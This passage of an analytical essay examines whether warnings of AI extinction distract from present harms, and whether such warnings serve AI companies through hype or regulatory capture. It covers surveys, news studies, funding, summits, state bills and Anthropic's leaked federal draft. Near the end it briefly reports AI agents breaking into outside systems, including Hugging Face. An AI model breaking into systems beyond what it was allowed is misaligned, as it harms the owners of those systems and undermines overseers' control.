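| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. If they also distracted people, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen, but six of the seven rose, mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That fall was not trivial, at about 5 percent of the scale's range, compared with 7 percent for the headlines' main effect in the first experiment. But the third experiment had more participants and found a small change in the opposite direction, so the fall was probably due to chance.

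Participants were also more worried about immediate risks to begin with. Whichever headlines they had read, they considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than a catastrophe for humanity, and more likely to do so. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. Perhaps they did not take literally the instruction to imagine that the catastrophe had happened.

Hoes and Gilardi recruited their samples through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology, but people who take paid surveys may not react to news as others do. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than a year of news coverage, and by 2024 even the group that read nothing had probably heard the extinction warnings many times. Hoes's own claim in the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future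 Scenarios* was more cautious than its title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The larger difficulty is that a participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas an editor has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. Even if every voter still cared as much about biased hiring software, a minister could drop it from a summit's agenda because famous scientists were asking for something else. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that a result about individuals does not show what happens to agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

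### What the news covers

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose count of effective altruist funding critics regularly cite, argues that journalists favour stories about extinction because fear attracts readers. According to Nieman Lab, she thinks this diverts coverage from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm AI causes.

Extinction does not appear to dominate news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorts the harms mentioned in 42,853 English-language articles about AI into six categories. The articles came from outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024. By number of articles, societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

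*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, used a different classification for a sample from six countries. It combined socioeconomic and environmental risks into a single category, which received the most coverage. The environment therefore looks neglected or prominent depending on which topics it is grouped with, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

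In these studies, the researchers could not collect most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, and for the six countries they obtained fewer than one in five. The rankings also pool nearly three years, so they cannot show whether present harms received less attention once extinction became news in spring 2023. In a count of articles, a front-page warning from Geoffrey Hinton has the same weight as a short item about a chatbot.

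Product news may displace more coverage of AI's present harms than extinction warnings do. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that nearly 60 percent of British articles on AI concerned the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Journalists were therefore neglecting AI's harms years before executives began warning of extinction. Some newspapers have done better since. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their coverage more critical than earlier accounts had assumed.

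### Grants and careers

Safety research has richer donors than ethics research, but their money would not necessarily have gone to ethics otherwise. Most of the large safety donors came to AI through effective altruism or communities close to it. If they had not feared extinction, they would probably have spent more on malaria or pandemics rather than on audits of hiring software.

The foundations that fund AI ethics research kept doing so after 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and the Humanity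 AI programme later promised $500 million. Funding therefore did not collapse, though ethics groups might have received more if extinction had not become a prominent cause.

Loi and colleagues argue more narrowly that research on existential risk takes a substantial share of alignment funding, so researchers may neglect problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions. This complaint is harder to dismiss because the two kinds of research compete more directly, since the same people have the skills to do either.

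The claim about careers has the least evidence on either side. Bristow and colleagues report a feeling among ethics researchers that the safety field is better organised, recruits students more effectively and places sympathisers in influential jobs. The philosophical essay *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 Washington Post article on how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Neither source shows how many of the students drawn to AI safety would otherwise have studied discrimination or surveillance. Some might have worked on making AI more powerful, or left the subject altogether.

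Bristow and colleagues also mention that some people suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that now spend heavily on safety. Mitchell and Gebru are the best-known examples. Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021. Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 over the Stochastic Parrots paper, although the company called her departure a resignation. But those events came more than two years before the extinction statement. They show a company reacting badly to criticism of its own products, which could happen whether or not anyone feared superintelligence.

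### Summits and laws

The strongest evidence for distraction comes from international meetings. At Bletchley Park in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control. The fourth dealt with AI's effects on society, such as on democracy and human rights. The British organisers argued that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves air pollution to others. The comparison works only if someone else takes up the remaining problems, and civil society groups had complained before the summit that nobody was doing so adequately.

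In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues argue that the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI left a "visibility gap" between speculative risks and real consequences. To show what the meetings had overlooked, they reviewed 167 academic papers on large AI models, most of them published between 2018 and mid-2023. They sorted the problems into 14 categories and mapped these by whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The problems also include privacy violations, unreliable answers and the extraction of labour and natural resources.

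The review is good evidence that researchers had documented a great many harms by the time ministers met. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not count what the governments' documents covered in the same way, so the review does not measure the gap between the research and those documents. They also included many papers that had not been peer reviewed, and they used the collection to show the range of concerns, not how severe or common each harm is.

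Legislation gives the distraction claim less support. Even the AI Now Institute presents Biden's executive order as a bright spot for accountability, and both the order and the EU's AI Act dealt with present harms as well as dangerous models. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. By then Congress had still not required licenses for advanced models, as people worried about extinction had wanted in 2023. Before the Act, Congress had done little about either kind of risk, and industry lobbying and partisan deadlock explain this at least as well as distraction does.

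In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians can attend to present harms while examining claims about future ones. The veto doesn't quite establish that, because legislators had already spent much of a session on SB 1047.

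The AI Now Institute's own account of the fight over SB 1047 complicates its argument. The institute describes the bill as a narrow attempt to set baseline rules, which the industry opposed with all its might, and says the bill's defeat opened the way for politicians to present all regulation as an enemy of innovation. If so, the defeat hurt people who wanted rules on present harms as well as the safety camp, and the two groups were not simply competing.

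The institute's argument about the kind of regulation is stronger than its argument about the amount. Most of the government work on safety was voluntary, and the American and British safety institutes developed some of their tests with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. Officials who work closely with companies on hypothetical dangers may become less willing to confront them over actual ones. Britain's decision in 2025 to end its safety institute's work on bias is the clearest example of a public body dropping work on present harms in favour of severe ones, though ministers cited security, not extinction, as the reason.

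### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues gathered the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it in a form they could test. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their version runs as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - (a) it increases hype and investment in AI;
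   - (b) technology executives dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) politicians focus their proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect in the first premise exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

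Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do, since it both attracted investors and made more people afraid. They add that a richer industry could in principle spend more on both present harms and extinction risks. This point is weak because critics fear that investors will fund more of the products that cause harm, and nothing obliges investors to fund remedies.

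Executives are prominent in the debate, but professors, politicians and campaigners also signed the extinction statement. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' influence to money and power they already had, and point out that tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their own products. They accept that calls for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but think companies would make such calls with or without warnings of extinction.

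Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But this is one case of a company forced to respond to public embarrassment, so it is weak evidence of what executives choose to emphasise when they meet legislators. Swoboda and colleagues base the claim about politicians on Newsom's decisions and Biden's order, and they treat Bletchley as an understandable exception.

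The first premise therefore fails mainly because nobody has shown that talk of extinction produced the effects, though several of them are at least partly real. The second premise is too strong, because attention to one danger can increase attention to another. For instance, Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew while extinction was in the news. This is weak evidence against distraction, since ChatGPT made people curious about everything to do with AI. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

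They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". That is fair to the version they tested, but that version is harder to defend than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects when one would be enough to cause some distraction. It also leaves out grants and careers, which matter a great deal to the people who make the argument. A more modest claim still holds: talk of extinction has sometimes displaced attention to present harms at particular meetings, and perhaps in the choice of research topics, without reducing public concern or preventing legislation.

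### Attempts to join the two agendas

One way to end the rivalry is to show that present harms can also lead to catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* argues that today's systems can endanger humanity without becoming superintelligent, because the political and social damage they do can make other existential risks worse. For instance, if AI-generated falsehoods destroy trust in public health agencies, governments will find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic. Even someone who cares only about extinction would therefore have a reason to work on misinformation.

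Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy, which keeps countries from cooperating and leaves them unable to deal with existential threats. They consider it about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, but think longtermists neglect it because long, complicated chains are hard to model. Anyone who wants to use such a chain to set priorities will face that difficulty too. The 2022 paper on risk factors left the relative likelihoods to later research.

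Ethics researchers also have a moral reason to be wary of this approach. It treats discrimination as important because of what it might lead to, but a person wrongly refused a job has suffered an injustice even if civilisation is safe. Loi and colleagues think the two perspectives will stay "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists set priorities by expected value, since present harms can never outweigh future ones in that calculation. Their objection has less force against people who fear AI without being longtermists, or who think rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future.

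To help the two sides cooperate in practice, Bristow and colleagues suggest that governments give different teams responsibility for different risks, that the two sides test their factual disagreements together, and that the public get more say through citizens' assemblies and similar processes. They also ask researchers to say so when they agree with the other side, since people trust an opponent's agreement more than an ally's. People from both fields have already signed open letters in favour of covering general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, restricting non-consensual deepfakes and giving legal protection to independent researchers who test AI systems. Even in March 2023, the Stochastic Parrots team agreed with the pause letter that synthetic media should carry watermarks, which they had proposed two years earlier.

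Some ethics researchers reject such cooperation with safety researchers because they do not accept that both sides have something valuable to offer. Bristow and colleagues believe that this is a minority view, but they withheld their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check this. Other ethics researchers would cooperate if safety researchers first admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

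Cooperation is easiest on rules that address both present harms and extinction risk, such as access for outside auditors. It is harder when the two sides have to share a budget. A regulator that can inspect models must still decide how many staff should look for biased decisions and how many for signs of deception. People who disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control will divide the staff differently.

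## Do the warnings serve the AI companies that make them?

Talk of extinction could benefit AI companies even if it didn't distract from present harms. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting the US government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted he would face accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance and was using frightening scenarios as marketing.

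Critics often conflate the charges of hype and regulatory capture, which require different evidence. The hype charge is that a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which attracts customers, investors and staff even if no law passes. The regulatory capture charge is that companies cite the danger to obtain rules that burden smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models more than themselves, which works only if the rules are binding. A company that publicly warned of the danger and then fought every bill would fit the hype charge but not the regulatory capture charge.

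### Danger as advertising

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI at the time. The decision made headlines around the world, which showed that a company could become better known by withholding a product. Nine months later OpenAI released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though a false alarm does not prove that the company acted in bad faith.

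The historian of technology Lee Vinsel later coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product but presents them as a threat. Executives can describe their own products this way too. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its founders both promoted AI and warned about it, telling prospective shareholders that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful could be used for ill as well as good.

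Anthropic's IPO filing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risks Anthropic listed included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weak evidence about motives. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and a company that does so is harder for disappointed shareholders to sue.

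Whether the warnings increase sales is also unclear. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, attributed the growth partly to demand for its coding tools, which customers presumably buy because they work. The investor Gavin Baker thinks the warnings are bad for business. He complained that Amodei had helped turn the public against AI and fuelled opposition to data centres. The warnings may hurt the industry and still help Anthropic, for instance by attracting researchers who worry about safety, but nobody has measured either effect.

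The charge that warnings are hype is strongest when nobody outside the company can check them. Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos were easier to check, and they alarmed national security officials in an administration that had no wish to promote the company. Amodei has said that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. The restricted release was also superb publicity, but if a model really is dangerous, critics can object only that its maker benefits from telling the truth.

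AI companies can also use reassurance to sell their products. In November 2026, a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", by which he meant repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different (Ya Libnan, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, 2026, a republished Axios story). Most people who publicly dismiss the danger also have money or a career at stake in AI.

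### How rules can protect the firms they bind

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, and officials design and operate it mainly for the industry's benefit. Most economists had previously assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public and sometimes do it badly.

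He began with what the state can do for a business. It can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and help firms fix prices. His example of keeping out competitors was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a single new company into the main American airline routes since its creation in 1938. An industry tends to get what it wants because a few firms each gain a great deal, while millions of customers each lose too little to study the matter or change their vote.

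In AI, a government licence could keep out new competitors, and open-weight models are the substitute that companies selling access to closed models have most reason to fear. Even a rule that mentions neither licences nor open-weight models can keep competitors out, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to write a safety plan, hire auditors and file reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

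The table gives a hypothetical example with invented figures. A rule costs every firm $5 million a year, and legislators then consider exempting firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Hypothetical firm | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start-up | $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| Growing rival | $600 million | 0.8% | 0.8% |
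| Market leader | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the exemption, the start-up's burden relative to its size is 500 times the market leader's, and it may well close. The exemption leaves the start-up better off than the leader and the growing rival with the heaviest burden, though not a ruinous one. Whether a safety rule protects incumbents therefore depends largely on the thresholds legislators choose.

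Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that regulation can strengthen large companies relative to their competitors. After it took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15 percent, and that the market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained relative to its competitors. This could happen without anyone intending it. But the GDPR applies to nearly every business, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a law that would apply to only a handful.

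Stigler's evidence also included cases where the stronger industry did not get its way. In the early 1930s American railways wanted low weight limits for lorries, which competed with them for freight. States where farmers owned many lorries tended to set higher limits. Capture is harder when the losers are organised, and those who stood to lose from AI regulation included Meta, the largest venture capital firms and thousands of start-ups. Stigler also observed that small firms usually have more influence in politics than in the market, which may be one reason AI bills exempt them.

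### From Andrew Ng to the "DMV for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. He said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied the next month in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. Andreessen cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists and chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers, and he thought the bootleggers usually win.

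That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. Days later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Hassabis rejected the accusation. All three critics had interests of their own, since Andreessen and Ng invest in AI start-ups and Meta was giving away its models to weaken rivals that charged for theirs.

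The charge that AI companies want heavy regulation to shut out competitors does not fit OpenAI's conduct in 2023 very well. Time reported that June that the company had lobbied European officials to loosen the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose models should not count as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI seems to have found it useful to support regulation in general while resisting specific rules.

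In 2025 the accusation came from the White House. After Clark wrote an essay describing AI as something people grow more than make, and do not fully understand, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused him of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from years of reporting on companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who shares the fear. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried but thought the company hypocritical, because its building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so.

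Amodei answered within days in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had just supported exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was by then running at $7 billion a year. Amodei also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

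A draft executive order that leaked the next month echoed Sacks's phrase. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported that the draft blamed state AI laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". One of the draft's examples was a Colorado law that deals mainly with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending, so fear of catastrophe is an unlikely explanation for it.

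The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House. On *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks called the supposed remark hubristic and repeated his claim that Amodei's strategy was regulatory capture.

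Amodei replied on X on 15 August. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quoted his complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, while many others see regulation as a check on companies. He said that Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the leading developers and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it had backed exempted companies below a revenue or training-cost threshold, or covered only the most advanced models. He wanted rules to leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks.

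Sacks answered that any regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses drivers in many American states and is known for long queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval, and that China would not impose the same delay on its own companies. Kahn reported that Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks advanced AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

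Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains find easier to follow. The comparison is too favorable to regulation, because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training an advanced model. But the high cost of training also weakens Sacks's case, because a company that can afford it can usually afford the paperwork, and the price of chips and electricity keeps out far more competitors than any AI law yet passed.

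Exemptions address only part of what Sacks said. They do not prevent delays, which would matter if the government had to test models before release, as Amodei had proposed in June. They also do not help start-ups that build on a large company's open-weight model. Such a start-up pays nothing under the rule, but it loses the model it relies on if the company decides that publishing it has become too risky.

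### Three state bills

State bills are a better test than speeches because companies had to take positions on specific text. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, pay for outside audits, be able to shut down models under their control and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or very costly damage. SB 53, which followed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* listed its requirements as published security policies, risk analyses, reports of serious incidents within 15 days and whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act was initially closer to SB 1047, but its final version was more like SB 53.

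| Bill | Developers covered | Positions of companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning one with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a cost above $10 million; no revenue threshold | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic sought weaker enforcement, then gave qualified support. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, supported it. | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. |
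| SB 53, California, 2025 | Those training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue; no cost threshold | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead. Technology trade groups opposed it. | Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. |
| RAISE Act, New York, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing and trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations costing over $100 million, or a cheaper model derived from one | Andreessen's firm opposed it. Clark criticised it, though Anthropic took no official position. | Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes before signing it in December 2025. |
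| RAISE Act, final version | Much the same as SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI supported it but preferred a federal law. | It takes effect in January 2027. |

The fight over SB 1047 counts against the view that the leading AI companies were united in seeking regulatory capture. Altman and Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, but OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate advanced models instead. It may have believed this, or it may have preferred to leave the matter to Congress because Congress was unlikely to act.

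Anthropic offered in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed new agency and most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), a critical commentary, wrongly claims that the company "publicly opposed" the bill. Anthropic did use its influence to weaken a rule that would apply to itself, which is self-interested but is the opposite of what Sacks accuses it of.

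The regulatory capture argument against SB 1047 was strongest for open-weight models. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from modified copies of their models as well as the originals, and anyone can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. A company that keeps its model on its own servers faces much less of this risk. The drafters limited the requirement to be able to shut down a model to copies the developer controls, and they moved responsibility for a fine-tuned model to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning it. Meta, Ng and others still thought the bill would discourage companies from publishing models.

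When Newsom vetoed the bill, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. The thresholds he objected to were the bill's main protection against regulatory capture.

SB 53 fits the charge somewhat better, because Anthropic openly wanted it. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* noted that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill. In its endorsement, Anthropic listed rivals that already had similar safety policies and warned that without a law they might be tempted to weaken those policies. When it later explained how it would comply, Anthropic said the law formalised practices "that responsible labs already voluntarily follow".

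Anthropic could have wanted this law out of self-interest or out of a sincere fear that competition would lead developers to cut corners. A law that requires what Anthropic already does adds almost nothing to its costs and stops competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. Economists call this tactic "raising rivals' costs." But the rivals here were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all large or well financed. The law exempted start-ups from its main duties and did not make developers responsible for modified copies of their models.

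Critics accuse Anthropic of crushing start-ups, but Clark, one of its co-founders, objected that the RAISE Act's fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill would also have bound Anthropic itself more tightly. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that the objection was mistaken because he had written the bill to exclude smaller companies.

Anthropic has also taken positions that hurt it politically. The Trump administration wanted a ban on state AI laws, and Anthropic annoyed White House officials in May 2025 by lobbying members of Congress against it (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In 2026 Anthropic supported a safety bill in Massachusetts alongside the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project, while OpenAI objected and recommended a requirement like one in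 Illinois. The theory of a united cartel cannot easily explain this division, which PYMNTS reported under the headline *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress its draft of a federal law. The draft put a framework Anthropic had published in June into legal language. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covered only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular review by outside evaluators.

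The dispute was about what the government could do if an evaluator found something alarming. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described the procedure:

1. The evaluator, whom the developer could pay, would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
2. The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
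3. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

The draft would also have replaced state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law.

The angriest responses came from people who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53 with Anthropic's support, said the draft left him "viscerally angry". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected his and other reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Calvin objected mainly to the combination of two provisions. One appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model. The other left that power to the federal government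 but made it very hard to use, because the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He concluded that the law would leave people less protected than they already were.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered, and he liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, especially on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write further rules. He also thought it strange that evaluators would not need a government licence, because companies could then shop around for the cheapest and least demanding evaluator. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s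 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft read like business interests winning out over safety.

Bullock suggested that the shutdown power was weak because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse a stronger one, a reason that did not involve profit. Anthropic had cause to worry, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon work in February and forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors in its share filing of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. But distrust of the president does not explain why the draft would have taken power from the states, and California and New York had not punished Anthropic.

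Anthropic's fullest answer came from Anthony Cimino, who leads its dealings with the federal government, and Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it limited state or federal regulation in some way. He also said that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, and that the draft went further than earlier proposals by letting a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model, and agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

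Mowshowitz objected that when a risk might be irreversible, the government should stop the model first and argue in court afterwards. He also pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer without causing anything close to $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths.

This draft fits Stigler's thesis better than it fits Sacks's version of it. It would not have covered small companies or most open-weight developers. The benefits, a single national rule and strong protection against a sudden order to stop, would have gone to the largest developers, including Anthropic's competitors. The draft is better evidence for Calvin's accusation that Anthropic accepted too little regulation for itself than for Sacks's accusation that it wants too much for others.

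### What Amodei offered as proof

Anthropic's response did not persuade Calvin. On 19 October he posted a list of nine things that made him doubt the company's priorities. They included enormous purchases of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, a weaker version of its safety policy, and the draft bill. He also mentioned a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems. Anthropic had blamed the incidents on misconfigured tests and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals, though it later retreated from the letter.

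Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that they included the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biology questions, Anthropic's part in SB 53 and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. According to Mowshowitz, who reprinted the exchange, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's points better, including the letter and the draft bill, and called the purchases and research spending ordinary business.

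Some of these decisions are better evidence than others. The biology filters are among the best, because they annoy paying customers and competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Refusing to sell to Chinese companies also cost Anthropic revenue, but the company also supports limits on exporting advanced chips to China, which hold back some of its cheapest competitors. Wilcox (2026), in a hostile opinion column, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, makes this point and adds that Anthropic's business depends on keeping its models closed, so it has a reason to cast suspicion on open-weight ones. Amodei says the position on chips has caused trouble with industry partners on which Anthropic depends. He also says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, but he did not specify in his reply which provisions it had wanted.

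Amodei's general defence is harder to test. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company sets an example that others have to follow, and says this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Under that strategy, almost anything that makes Anthropic richer or its models more capable also counts as good for safety, so a sincere executive and a cynical one would make most of the same decisions and give the same reasons for them.

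### Telling belief from self-interest

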